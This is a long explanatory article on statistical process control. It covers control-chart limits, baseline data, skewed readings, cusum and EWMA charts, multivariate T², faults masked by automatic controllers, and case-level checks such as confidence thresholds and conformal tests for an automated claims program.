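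Readings inside the limits can still form a pattern worth investigating. Mohammed and colleagues imagine a process that does badly every Monday without ever crossing a limit. Many charts signal when eight successive points fall on the same side of the average. Any given eight points will do this by chance 1 time in 128. Each extra rule brings more false alarms, and some rules do not work. A popular rule for spotting trends, which looks for a run of steadily rising or falling points, turned out not to detect them. Charts with memory, which combine successive readings, are often better at finding small lasting changes.

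### When successive readings resemble each other

Chlorine in a large tank changes slowly, so a high reading at three o'clock probably follows a high one at two, a pattern called autocorrelation. It makes the estimate of variation from neighbouring readings too low, because those readings differ less than readings taken further apart.

If successive readings have a correlation of r, the average change between them is multiplied by √(1 − r). If r is 0.5, the water works would estimate its standard deviation at 0.035 instead of 0.05 and set its limits at 0.89 and 1.11. About 3.4% of readings would then fall outside the limits even when nothing was wrong. The correlation appears on the chart as slow waves and clumps of signals, and staff can check for it by plotting each reading against the previous one.

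Specialists disagree about how much correlation between successive readings makes it necessary to correct the limits. Mohammed and colleagues report that Donald Wheeler found correction necessary only when r is above about 0.6, but Maragah and Woodall found that even moderate correlation can harm a chart's performance. For an hourly chart that calls somebody out at night, the stricter view looks right, because the limits are already 29% too narrow at r = 0.5. The problem is also growing, because automated plants take readings more often and readings closer together are more alike.

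Taking fewer readings, or averaging them over longer periods, reduces the correlation but loses information. A more common remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and to chart the prediction errors. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise fitting the model to the first part of the baseline and using the second part to calculate the errors and set the limits. A model fits the data it came from better than it fits new data, so errors from the first part would make the limits too narrow. However, the predictions soon adjust to a lasting change, so the errors shrink even though the change persists. With r at 0.5, a rise of 0.10 adds 0.10 to the first prediction error but only 0.05 to later ones.

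### How much baseline data is enough

The average run length is very sensitive to the estimated standard deviation. If the estimate is 10% too low, the limits are set at 2.7 actual standard deviations, and the average run length falls from 370 readings to about 144, or six days. If it is 10% too high, the average run length rises to about 1,030 and the chart is slower to detect real problems. An error of 10% is common with 50 baseline readings.

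The table shows how much chance variation in the baseline data can change the result. It assumes independent, normally distributed readings and the ordinary formula for the standard deviation, and it ignores the smaller error in the average.

| Baseline readings | One chart in ten has an average run length below | One chart in ten has an average run length above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65 | 2,400 |
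| 100 | 150 | 920 |
| 1,000 | 280 | 490 |

Operators cannot tell from a plant's chart which end of the row it is near, at least until it has run for a while. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found the same problem in a chart with memory. They chose a threshold that would give an average run length of 100 if the true process mean were known, then estimated that mean from past data. Even with 1,000 baseline readings, the average run length varied substantially from one baseline to another.

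Control limits calculated from baseline data can be too narrow. One remedy is to widen them by an amount that depends on the baseline. A computer estimates the distribution of the readings and generates many artificial baselines of the same size from it. Because the distribution behind these baselines is known, the computer can compare the limit a user would have chosen from each one with the limit actually needed. The user then widens the real limit enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90% of cases, so that about nine in ten users get at least the run length they asked for.

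For normally distributed readings, the adjustment can be calculated directly. A 90% chance of a run length of at least 370 requires limits at about 3.3 estimated standard deviations with 100 baseline readings, and about 3.1 with 1,000. Gandy and Kvaløy describe the resulting delay in detection as modest. It would not be trivial at the water works, where limits at 3.3 would lengthen the average time to catch a lasting rise of 0.10 mg/L from six hours to ten.

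Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior*, objects that such limits are often too wide and that the guarantee behind them is hard to explain to the people who use the chart. He instead chooses limits that fix the chance of a false alarm within a planned number of points, for example 25% within 1,000, allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. This is easier to explain to a plant manager. Both papers reject the more obvious fix of making the run length right on average over all possible baselines. A few lucky baselines give very long run lengths and pull the average up, so the correction can tighten the limits and cause more early false alarms.

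Recommended baseline sizes vary because control limits serve different purposes. Mohammed and colleagues think the traditional 20 to 25 points are reasonable for judging whether a process is stable, and they accept provisional limits calculated from fewer points and revised later. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart that must achieve a specified false-alarm rate would generally need an impractically large baseline. Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, found that at least 100 groups of readings kept the average error in run length near 1%, but this result is for one specialised chart in short production runs. Even when the average error is small, the error can vary widely between individual users.

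The water works can reasonably calculate its first limits from a day's readings while an operator is present anyway, recalculate them after a week, and wait until it has several hundred readings before using the chart to decide whether to call someone at night.

### The dispute over skewed data

Many measurements, such as repair costs, waiting times and the times between breakdowns, have mostly low values and a long tail of higher ones. People have argued since the 1930s about whether three-sigma limits suit such data, and Woodall describes disputes over control charts as "frequent and often very intense".

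The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that data need not be normal to be plotted. Both also distrust transforming data to make them look normal, such as by taking logarithms, because this can hide the outliers the chart should find. Woodall has become more opposed to such transformations over time. The 2008 tutorial suggested taking the square root twice for skewed data, while the 2023 paper advises using transformations sparingly, if at all, and never before the process is stable. The two sides differ over what to do once a process is stable and its readings are clearly skewed.

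Wheeler favors keeping the limits at three sigma. In a 2015 column for Quality Digest, he explained that statisticians normally pick a false-alarm rate and calculate limits from a known distribution, whereas Shewhart fixed the limits and let the rate vary because the distribution is rarely known well enough. For any distribution with a standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most one value in nine (about 11%) lies beyond three sigma. Wheeler argued that for any mound-shaped distribution the figure is at most 1.9%.

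That ceiling is too low as a general rule. A distribution with 85% of its values in a narrow spike at the average and the rest spread evenly over a wide range has a single peak, yet 4.9% of its values can lie beyond three sigma. For common skewed shapes, though, Wheeler's figure is about right. With an exponential distribution, the standard model for times between random events, 1.8% of values exceed the upper limit, or one in 55. The rate rises to about 2.6% when the limits are calculated from the differences between neighbouring readings. A reader replying to Wheeler's *The Normality Myth* (2019) simulated 10,000 exponential values and got 2.45%.

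Wheeler's stronger argument is against the alternative of fitting a distribution and placing the limits at chosen percentiles, because the fitted shape depends heavily on the few most extreme values. He took 25 numbers from a normal distribution, one unusually large, and fitted a curve that matched their average, spread and shape. Three of the 25 values were impossible under that curve. Each time he changed only the largest value, he got a different curve. He had picked the most extreme of 10,000 such sets, so the example doesn't show how often fitting goes this badly wrong. He later added a note that he had somewhat overstated his case, because he had forgotten that for some families of distributions the average and spread are enough to estimate the shape.

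Zwetsloot and colleagues reply that a high share of readings inside the limits doesn't show how well the chart detects a change. On a chart of the times between sensor failures, the lower three-sigma limit is negative or zero, so no time can fall below it. If the sensor starts failing twice as often, the average time halves, and the chance of exceeding the upper limit drops from one in 55 to one in about 3,000. The chart therefore signals less often when the sensor gets worse. For ongoing monitoring of data like these, they recommend setting limits at percentiles of a suitable distribution.

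Averaging helps because averages are closer to normally distributed than single readings. SAS, the statistical software company, advises grouping readings where there is a sensible way to. But Huberts et al. (2018) caution that a control chart depends on the tails of the distribution, where averages can still differ noticeably from a normal distribution.

Wheeler also holds that real signals usually far outnumber false alarms. That may be true of a factory at the start of an improvement effort, when trouble is common, but it fits an unattended plant less well. After six months of reliable running, real trouble should be rare, and false alarms could easily make up most of the calls. Another reader of the 2019 column described bacterial counts in pharmaceutical clean rooms, where staff must formally investigate every point outside the limits, so a false-alarm rate of 2.5% means a great deal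 of wasted work.

In most cases, the amount of baseline data should determine whether a plant uses three-sigma or percentile limits. When readings are normally distributed, one in 741 exceeds the upper three-sigma limit by chance. A baseline of 500 readings will on average contain less than one value that extreme, so a percentile limit would depend almost entirely on the fitted curve, and Wheeler's warning applies. A six-month trial yields about 4,400 hourly readings and perhaps six such values, enough for a rough check on the curve. Three-sigma limits are safer with a short baseline, provided staff check that readings can cross each limit in the direction that matters. Percentile limits should do better on skewed data if the baseline is long and stable.

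## Detecting slow drift, unusual combinations and hidden faults

A chart with three-sigma limits detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the average chlorine level at the water works rises by one standard deviation, from 1.00 to 1.05 mg/L, each hourly reading has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 1.15. The chart then takes 44 readings on average to signal, or nearly two days. A rise half that size takes 155 readings, or six and a half days.

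Such a small rise matters only as a symptom, for example of a sensor that has started to drift and will keep drifting. A simple chart can also fail to flag two readings that are each normal but inconsistent with each other, and it may show no sign of a fault while a controller is compensating for it.

### Run rules

One remedy is to keep the simple chart and add rules about patterns. Western Electric, the Bell system's manufacturing company, published a well-known set in 1956. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three that supplement the ordinary limits. Under these rules, the chart also signals when two of the last three readings are more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, when four of the last five are more than one standard deviation away on the same side, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of the average.

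The four-out-of-five rule shows why patterns help. While the process is stable, a given set of five readings has a 0.28% chance of including at least four above 1.05 mg/L. Once the average has risen to 1.05 mg/L, half of all readings exceed that level and the chance rises to 19%. With all the rules in use, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after about nine readings instead of 44.

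Combining rules causes more false alarms. Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives a false-alarm rate of one in 91.75 readings for a typical combination. At the water works, that would be a needless call about every four days instead of every fifteen.

Analyse-it recommends choosing the rules before looking at the chart, since anyone who looks for patterns afterwards will probably find one. It also considers most of the extra rules suitable only for bringing a process under control. During that work, an engineer is already studying the chart and can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, which is much less trouble than driving to the plant at night.

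### Cumulative sum charts

A simple chart judges each reading alone and then ignores it. The cumulative sum chart, or cusum, which Page proposed in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Staff first convert each reading into standard deviations from the baseline average, y = (reading − 1.00)/0.05. The sum for upward shifts is then

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + y − k)

and the chart signals when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects downward shifts. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

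The constant k makes the sum fall when nothing is wrong. In a stable process y averages zero, so each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and the "max" stops it from going below zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, y averages 1 and each reading raises the sum by 0.5 on average, so the sum takes about ten readings to climb from 0 to 5.

Here are eight invented readings from the water works, in which the chlorine level rises after the first hour:

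| Hour | Reading (mg/L) | y | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

In hour 1 the calculation gives 0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, so the sum stays at zero. In hour 2 it is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and in hour 3 it is 0.3 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.4. The sum passes 5 in hour 8. No reading comes near 1.15, and none of the Western Electric rules has signalled yet.

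The sum also helps the operator estimate when the trouble began. It was last at zero in hour 1, so the operator can start reading the maintenance log at hour 2. The average of the seven readings since then, 1.067 mg/L, is an estimate of the new level.

The best k is half the shift that staff want to find, measured in standard deviations. Bourazas (2026) states in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that a chart with this k finds a shift of that size faster on average than any other chart with the same false-alarm run length. The advantage applies only to the chosen shift. A small k makes the chart slow to react to large shifts, and a large k makes it slow to react to small ones.

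A process needs closer monitoring when it restarts after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes Lucas and Crosier's "head start", in which staff start both sums at h/2 instead of zero. If the process is still off by one standard deviation, the chart signals after 6.35 readings on average instead of 10.4. If the repair did work, the sums soon drop back towards zero, and the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

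### Moving averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Roberts proposed in 1959, is easier to explain to the people who use it. Each new value mixes the latest reading with the previous value:

z(new) = λ × reading + (1 − λ) × z(old)

With λ = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. The calculation starts from the baseline average of 1.00, so the first reading in the table gives 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.994. The second gives 0.2 × 1.04 + 0.8 × 0.994 = 1.003, and the third gives 1.019.

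Because averaging cancels much of the scatter, the limits are closer together than on a simple chart. They settle at L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)) on either side of the average, where σ is the standard deviation of single readings and L sets the false-alarm rate. For λ = 0.2 the square root is exactly one third, so with L = 2.938 the limits at the water works are 1.00 ± 0.049. The moving average is 1.043 in hour 7 and crosses the upper limit in hour 8, when it reaches 1.057, so this chart signals in the same hour as the cusum.

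Either the moving average chart or the cusum chart may signal a change first, depending on the data. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of fifteen random values whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. None of the values crosses the three-sigma limits, but the moving average chart signals on the third value after the change and the cusum chart on the fifth.

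### Which chart to use

The same chapter calculates average run lengths for normally distributed, independent readings with a known average and standard deviation:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Simple chart | Cusum (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | EWMA (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
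| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.95 |

The cusum detects a shift of one standard deviation about as fast as the full set of run rules, with about a fifth as many false alarms. That is a strong reason to prefer it for routine unattended monitoring. The simple chart is still slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more.

The simple chart is much better than the cusum at catching brief spikes. A cusum that stands at zero signals on a single reading only if that reading exceeds 1.275 mg/L, so a one-hour spike to 1.20 mg/L has a 7% chance of causing a signal, compared with 84% on the simple chart. By the next hour, the chlorine is back to normal and the cusum is falling again.

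Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a simple chart alongside a cusum or a moving average. Running both produces more false alarms, about one every 206 readings with the settings in the table if the two charts' false alarms never coincide. Moving the simple chart's limits out to 3.5 standard deviations brings the rate back to about one every 380 readings, and the spike to 1.20 still has a 69% chance of causing a signal. A plant that wants only one chart could use a moving average with λ = 0.4, which performs well on lasting shifts of every size in the table.

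The run lengths are also for a shift that is present from the first reading. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that some newer methods do well on this test but badly when a process changes after a long stable period, as most processes do.

Charts with memory depend heavily on an accurate baseline average. If the water works sets its average 0.01 mg/L too low, the simple chart's average gap between false alarms drops from 370 readings to about 310, but the cusum's drops from 465 to about 190, because the cusum adds the same small error every hour. Correlation between successive readings is also a bigger problem for charts with memory than for a simple chart, because a slow natural wave looks just like a small shift.

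A control chart can be too sensitive. Zwetsloot and colleagues criticise research on control charts for assuming that every change, however small, must be detected as fast as possible. If shifts of one standard deviation have passed without harm at the water works, staff can set k to 1 so that the chart targets shifts of two standard deviations. They might also let a cusum signal wait until morning, since a shift that took ten hours to detect is seldom an emergency.

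### Changes in scatter

A fault can make readings more erratic without changing their average. To detect this, the chapter recommends a second cusum, based on the square root of each reading's distance from the average. This cusum takes 19 readings to detect a 50% increase in the standard deviation, whereas a simple chart of the same square roots takes 103.

That comparison overstates the cusum's advantage, because taking square roots shrinks the extreme readings that a simple chart relies on. An ordinary chart of the untransformed chlorine readings, set to the same false-alarm rate, detects the increase in about 18 readings. The second cusum is more useful for diagnosis. When the scatter grows, the cusum of the readings may cross its threshold only briefly, while the cusum of the square roots crosses its threshold and stays beyond it. An operator who sees that pattern would suspect a loose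 connection before suspecting a wrong dose.

### Readings that are normal only separately

Suppose the water works also records the flow of water through the plant and the speed of the dosing pump. The pump speeds up when more water passes, so the two have a correlation of 0.9. High flow is routine when the pump is running fast, but if the pump is slow, the town is getting too little chlorine or soon will.

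Separate charts cannot tell these cases apart. If flow is two standard deviations above its average and pump speed two below, each is comfortably inside its limits. Harold Hotelling's T² statistic, from 1947, measures how unusual the pair is. For two standardised readings y₁ and y₂ with correlation r,

T² = (y₁² − 2r·y₁y₂ + y₂²)/(1 − r²)

Readings of +2 and +2 give (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2, while readings of +2 and −2 give (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. If the averages, standard deviations and correlation are known accurately, a limit of 11.8 gives the usual false-alarm rate of 0.27%, so the first pair is well below the limit and the second is far above it.

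Rewriting the pair as a sum and a difference makes the reason clearer. When two standardised readings have a correlation of 0.9, their sum has a variance of 2(1 + 0.9) = 3.8 and their difference has a variance of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. T² is the squared sum divided by 3.8, plus the squared difference divided by 0.2. Readings of +2 and −2 have a difference of 4, which is nearly nine standard deviations from its mean of zero.

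On a plot of one reading against the other, the separate limits form a rectangle and the T² limit forms a narrow, tilted ellipse. The ellipse extends past the rectangle at two corners, so T² also accepts some pairs that separate charts would reject. For example, it accepts readings of +3.2 and +3.2, which give a T² of 10.8. Accepting that pair might be right during the busiest hour of the year, but a plant with a separate reason to worry about high flow should keep the flow chart too.

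T² doesn't identify which variable is at fault, so a value of 80 could come from a failing pump or a broken flow meter. It also depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8 and staff have used 0.9, more than 2% of ordinary pairs exceed the limit, about eight times the intended rate. Like the simple chart, T² uses only the latest readings, so it is slow to detect small shifts.

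In *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026) object that T² assumes readings are independent over time and jointly normal, and they consider joint normality rare in practice. They propose estimating how common each combination of readings is in the baseline. They fit a separate distribution to each variable and join the distributions with a copula, a function that describes how the variables depend on one another even when the relationship isn't a straight line. The chart plots the estimated density of each new combination and signals when it is too low. This method is more flexible than T², but staff can make more mistakes, such as choosing the wrong copula. For two roughly normal variables, T² is easier to check by hand.

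### Many charts at once

A plant with fifty hourly charts should expect three false alarms a day. Wider limits can reduce that number, but they make real shifts much slower to detect. For the fifty charts together to give one false alarm every 370 hours, each would need limits at about 4.04 standard deviations. Finding a shift of two standard deviations would then take 48 readings instead of six.

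The alternative is to accept more signals and decide which to look at first. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that the most critical quality problems must come first. These may not be the most surprising readings. Suppose two charts signal in the same hour. Chlorine reads 1.20 mg/L, which is four standard deviations above its average but only a fifth of the way from that average to the acceptable limit of 2.0. The cloudiness of the filtered water, which averages 0.16 units with a standard deviation of 0.04, reads 0.28. That is only three standard deviations above average, but 86% of the way from the average to a regulatory limit of 0.3. An operator who can investigate only one should choose the filter.

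Distance to the acceptable limit is a rough guide to urgency, since it ignores how fast a reading is moving and what happens if it reaches the limit. Staff can account for both by setting a fixed order of priority in advance. They can also group charts that depend on the same equipment. If one power supply feeds six sensors and all six charts signal within a minute, the operator can then treat the signals as one problem.

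Combining the data before charting it reduces the number of charts, but it can hide a fault in a single source. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes this trade-off at a General Electric plant where five reactors made batches of a polymer resin. A single chart for several reactors collects data faster, so it reveals a shared problem sooner. If three reactors all shift by one standard deviation, a cusum that takes ten readings to signal needs only three or four batches from each. But if just one of the three shifts, the average shift across all batches is a third of a standard deviation, which is less than k, so the sum tends to fall and the fault could go unnoticed for a long time. Opposite shifts in two reactors could also cancel out.

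The engineers used one chart for each of the two groups of reactors that shared equipment, because experience at the plant had shown that changes usually affected a whole group. The claims office would probably chart each garage separately, since a dishonest garage does not affect its neighbours' invoices.

### When automatic correction hides a fault

All these charts assume that a fault will change the readings. A feedback controller is there to prevent exactly that.

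Suppose the dosing pump at the water works normally runs at 40% of full speed. Deposits build up in its pipe, and each day they reduce the pump's output at any given speed by 2% of the original amount. As the chlorine reading dips slightly, the controller speeds up the pump, which reaches 50% by day 10, 67% by day 20 and 100% by day 30. Throughout the month the chlorine averages 1.00 mg/L and the control chart shows nothing unusual.

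After day 30 the pump is at full speed and the controller can make no further correction. If the concentration falls in line with the dose, it averages 0.90 by day 32 and the chart soon signals. The fault is a month old by the time the operator is called.

The handover could easily come earlier and at a worse time. Say a storm on day 20 muddies the river, and the water needs twice the usual dose. A clean pump could deliver two and a half times that usual dose, but this one can deliver only one and a half times. The chlorine level drops within hours, and the operator has to deal with the storm and the blocked pipe together.

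In January 1997, a Comair turboprop approaching Detroit on autopilot crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The NTSB's report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), found that a thin, rough layer of ice had built up on the wings while the aircraft was flying slowly. During a left turn, the aircraft began to roll too far left. The autopilot turned the control wheel right to counter the roll, but the bank kept increasing. At about 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected automatically, as designed, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down within seconds.

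The investigators concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the wheel, realised that the aircraft was handling abnormally and increased their speed. The autopilot removed this warning, but the investigators gave the probable cause as failures by the US aviation regulator, including inadequate certification standards for flight in ice and a failure to require adequate minimum speeds. Among other changes, the NTSB called for an audible warning when an aircraft banks or pitches beyond what its autopilot is allowed to command, to alert the crew before the autopilot disconnects.

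An office can hide trouble in the same way. Suppose the claims office adjusts its program every morning so that exactly 400 claims a day go to staff. If doubtful claims double, the office will raise the program's threshold for suspicion to keep the count at 400. A chart of claims sent to staff would stay flat while the program automatically paid more and more doubtful claims.

### Charting the controller's effort

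The remedy is to chart the controller's actions as well as its results. At the water works, staff would chart pump speed. If the speed normally averages 40% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, its upper control limit is 49%. The average speed passes this limit on day 10, and some hourly readings will pass it days earlier. Staff then have about three weeks to clean the pipe before the pump reaches full speed. The claims office can likewise chart its daily threshold.

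Pump speed also rises for ordinary reasons, such as a busy morning or a warm river, so charting speed alone would give many false alarms. Staff can remove much of this routine variation by charting speed divided by flow, or they can predict speed from flow and temperature and chart the difference between the actual and predicted speeds. A fixed limit for spare capacity is also useful. A rule that calls someone when the pump reaches 80% would do so on day 25, even if a badly chosen baseline had made the control limits too wide.

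Engineers took some time to combine the two methods because control engineering and statistics developed largely apart. Control engineers adjusted processes, while statisticians looked for causes. According to Vander Wiel and colleagues, MacGregor was apparently the first to suggest to statisticians, in 1988, that they chart a process already under automatic control. He described such control as "bandaids" that can hide what ought to be fixed. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) distinguishes monitoring a process from regulating it, and shows how the best control scheme depends on the nature of the disturbances, the response of the process and the costs. A plant that treats monitoring and regulating as separate jobs has no reason to stop monitoring once it installs a controller.

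The General Electric plant shows how much of a change a controller can hide. The engineers wanted each batch of resin to have a viscosity of 100 and normally added 50 gallons of catalyst, both in coded units. They estimated that each extra gallon raised viscosity by 1.5. After each batch, the controller set the next dose from the last dose and the last viscosity reading. If a lasting change in the raw material lowers viscosity by 10, the first batch falls short of the target by the full 10 units, the second by 4.2, the third by 2.9, and later batches by about 2.6. By then the controller is adding about 5 extra gallons to every batch, which offsets three quarters of the change.

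Random variation from batch to batch had a standard deviation of about 2.8. A simple chart therefore has only one good chance to catch the change, on the first batch, because the miss then shrinks to less than one standard deviation. The engineers used a cusum, which is good at detecting small, lasting misses. They also left out integral action, a common controller feature that keeps adjusting until no lasting error remains. It would have brought the average viscosity back to target, but it would also have removed the lasting miss that showed something had changed.

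Vander Wiel and colleagues charted only the viscosity. They argued that, under a known control rule, the doses and the viscosity readings contain the same information, because an engineer can calculate either series from the other. This is true only while the equipment follows the rule. If a valve sticks or a pump reaches full speed, the dose delivered no longer matches the dose the controller ordered. With integral action, the output still contains the information in principle, but most of it is in a brief disturbance that is easy to miss on a chart. Charting both series is an easy precaution.

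The plant's figures show that its output improved while the underlying process got worse. In a 1988 sample, when operators adjusted the catalyst by hand, the typical miss was 4.15 units, and the engineers estimated that it would have been 6.00 without adjustment. In a 1989 sample under automatic control, the typical miss was 3.48, but it would have been an estimated 8.62 without adjustment. Anyone who looked only at the finished resin would have concluded that the process had become steadier.

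The cusum signals led staff to a faulty catalyst valve, which had been leaving catalyst in the feed line. Most of the other signals coincided with identifiable heating or cooling problems. The engineers reprogrammed the temperature control, which reduced the variation further, and the company began rebuilding the heat-exchange system. The standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35% after the controller and the chart were introduced, but other engineering work was under way at the same time, so the chart's share of that improvement is unknown. The valve and heating problems are better evidence that the chart helped, because the controller alone would have gone on compensating for them.

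A chart of effort can't distinguish a blocked pipe from a drifting sensor. Suppose the pump at the water works is fine, but the chlorine sensor under-reads by a further 0.02 mg/L each day. The controller raises the dose to keep the reading at 1.00. After ten days the water actually contains 1.20 mg/L, and after fifty days it reaches the acceptable limit of 2.0. Both charts look just as they would with a blocked pipe, showing steady chlorine and a rising pump speed, but cleaning the pipe would not fix the fault. To tell the two faults apart, someone has to test a water sample with a different instrument.

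## Deciding whether a single case is inside the range

The error rate on the claims office's chart can stay level at 2% for years, but with 1,600 claims a day, the program still makes about 32 wrong payments daily. The chart doesn't show which claims are wrong, so a case-level check has to find them before the money goes out.

A check on a single claim can use only what the office knows at the time: the claim form, the policy, the program's output and the record of past claims. The office learns later, if at all, whether the payment was right. Every case-level check therefore relies on a stand-in for a wrong decision, such as a large amount or a low confidence score, and can be no better than the match between that stand-in and actual wrong decisions.

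### Fixed rules

The simplest checks are rules that somebody writes in advance. The claims office might hand off every claim above $5,000, every claim for an injury and every claim with a missing policy number. Staff can explain these rules to a customer in a sentence, and the rules work from the first day without any past data.

Some of the rules serve purposes other than catching likely errors. The program may be no more likely to get a $50,000 claim wrong than a $500 one, but the mistake can cost a hundred times as much. The injury rule limits the program to cases it has been tested on and is authorised to decide.

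Missing data is the least controversial reason for a hand-off. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, the software produced no score for 306 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Radiologists read those women's X-rays in the usual way, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

Fixed rules are crude near their limits. A claim for $4,990 passes and one for $5,010 does not, and a garage that learns the limit can split an $8,000 repair into two invoices. Adding up all the claims on a policy over a month would catch that. Rules also cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. A $3,000 repair to a car worth $2,000 could pass because it is under the limit, involves no injury and has a complete form.

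### The model's confidence

If a statistical model makes the decision, its own output can serve as a check. Many models calculate a score for each possible answer and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

share of answer i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over all answers)

Suppose the claims program gives "pay in full" a score of 3, "pay a reduced amount" 1 and "refuse" 0. These scores convert to shares of 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest share, 84%, is the model's confidence, and the office can hand off any claim whose confidence is below a chosen level.

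Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer tends to be higher when the answer is correct than when it is wrong or the input is "out-of-distribution", meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. They offered this probability as a baseline for other methods to beat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still counted it among the most competitive methods, although they think poorly of the whole family of methods.

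A confidence of 84% does not mean an 84% chance of being right. If the program doubled all its scores, to 6, 2 and 0, its confidence would rise to 98% without any new information about the claim. The office can correct the scale by comparing confidence with results, but even a correct scale may not help. If a program gives every claim 95% confidence and is right on 95% of them, its scale is accurate, but the office can't use it to pick out the wrong decisions. For a hand-off, the exact figures matter less than having the wrong decisions near the bottom of the ranking.

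### Trading coverage for accuracy

Letting a model decide only some cases is called selective prediction. Its two main measures are coverage, which is the share of all cases the procedure decides alone, and the error rate among accepted cases, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong. At the claims office, coverage is 80% and the error rate is 2%.

To see how one affects the other, suppose experienced clerks decide all 2,000 of one day's claims themselves. The office compares their answers with the program's, ranks the claims by the program's confidence and counts the errors above each possible threshold. These figures are invented:

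| Claims the program decides | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error rate among accepted cases | Error rate among the claims just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40% | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,200 | 60% | 12 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 1,600 | 80% | 32 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1,700 | 85% | 44 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100 | 5.0% | 19% |

Raising coverage from 80% to 85% increases the overall error rate only from 2.0% to 2.6%, but the program wrongly decides 12 of the 100 claims that the office would no longer hand off. The relevant comparison is between those 12 errors and the cost of a clerk's time to handle the 100 claims.

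The sorting is also rough. At 80% coverage in the table, the 400 claims that go to staff include 68 of the program's 100 errors, so the clerk only confirms the program's decision on the other 332. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the error rate would be 5% at every level of coverage, so handing off more claims would not make the remaining payments safer.

One day's count gives only an estimate of the error rate. With 32 errors in 1,600 claims, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%. A threshold also tends to have a lower error rate on the claims used to choose it than on new ones, so staff should choose it with one set of claims and measure the error rate with another.

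### Distance from familiar cases

The $3,000 repair to a $2,000 car is unusual only as a combination. Staff can also detect this by calculating the T² statistic, which compared flow with pump speed at the water works, from repair cost and car value. They could instead measure the claim's distance from the most similar past claims, which works better when ordinary claims form several separate clusters.

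An image has too many pixels for a direct comparison to mean much, so engineers usually compare its features, the numbers that the model calculates just before it scores the answers. In one common method, described by Li and colleagues, engineers find the centre of each category's training images in feature space. They then measure how far a new image is from the nearest centre, adjusting for the spread and correlation of the features.

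### A conformal check

A distance of 7.3 means little without a cutoff. A conformal check provides one for any measure of strangeness. The office sets aside 999 past claims that it did not use in building the measure and calculates how strange each one is. When a new claim arrives, the program counts how many of the 999 are at least as strange. If there are 4,

p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5/1000 = 0.5%

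The extra 1 on the top and bottom is the new claim itself. With a threshold of 1%, this claim goes to a clerk.

If the new claim comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. Its p is 1% or less only when it is one of the ten strangest, which has a 10/1000 chance of happening. Ties can only lower this chance. On average, the office therefore refers at most 1% of familiar claims, or 20 a day out of 2,000. Unlike the usual limit for T², this guarantee doesn't require the data to follow a bell-shaped curve.

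The 1% is an average over all the baselines the office might have drawn. For nine baselines in ten, the long-run rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%, or roughly 11 to 31 claims a day. With a baseline of only 50 claims, the lowest possible p is 1/51, or about 2%, so the office would never refer a claim at a 1% threshold.

The guarantee also depends on new claims continuing to resemble the old ones. After a hailstorm, the share of referred claims could jump well above 1%, which a process-level chart of daily referrals would show. The guarantee applies to familiar claims as a whole, not to each type of claim. If 5% of them are for motorcycles, the office could still meet the guarantee while handing off one in five motorcycle claims and no others. A separate baseline for motorcycle claims would fix this.

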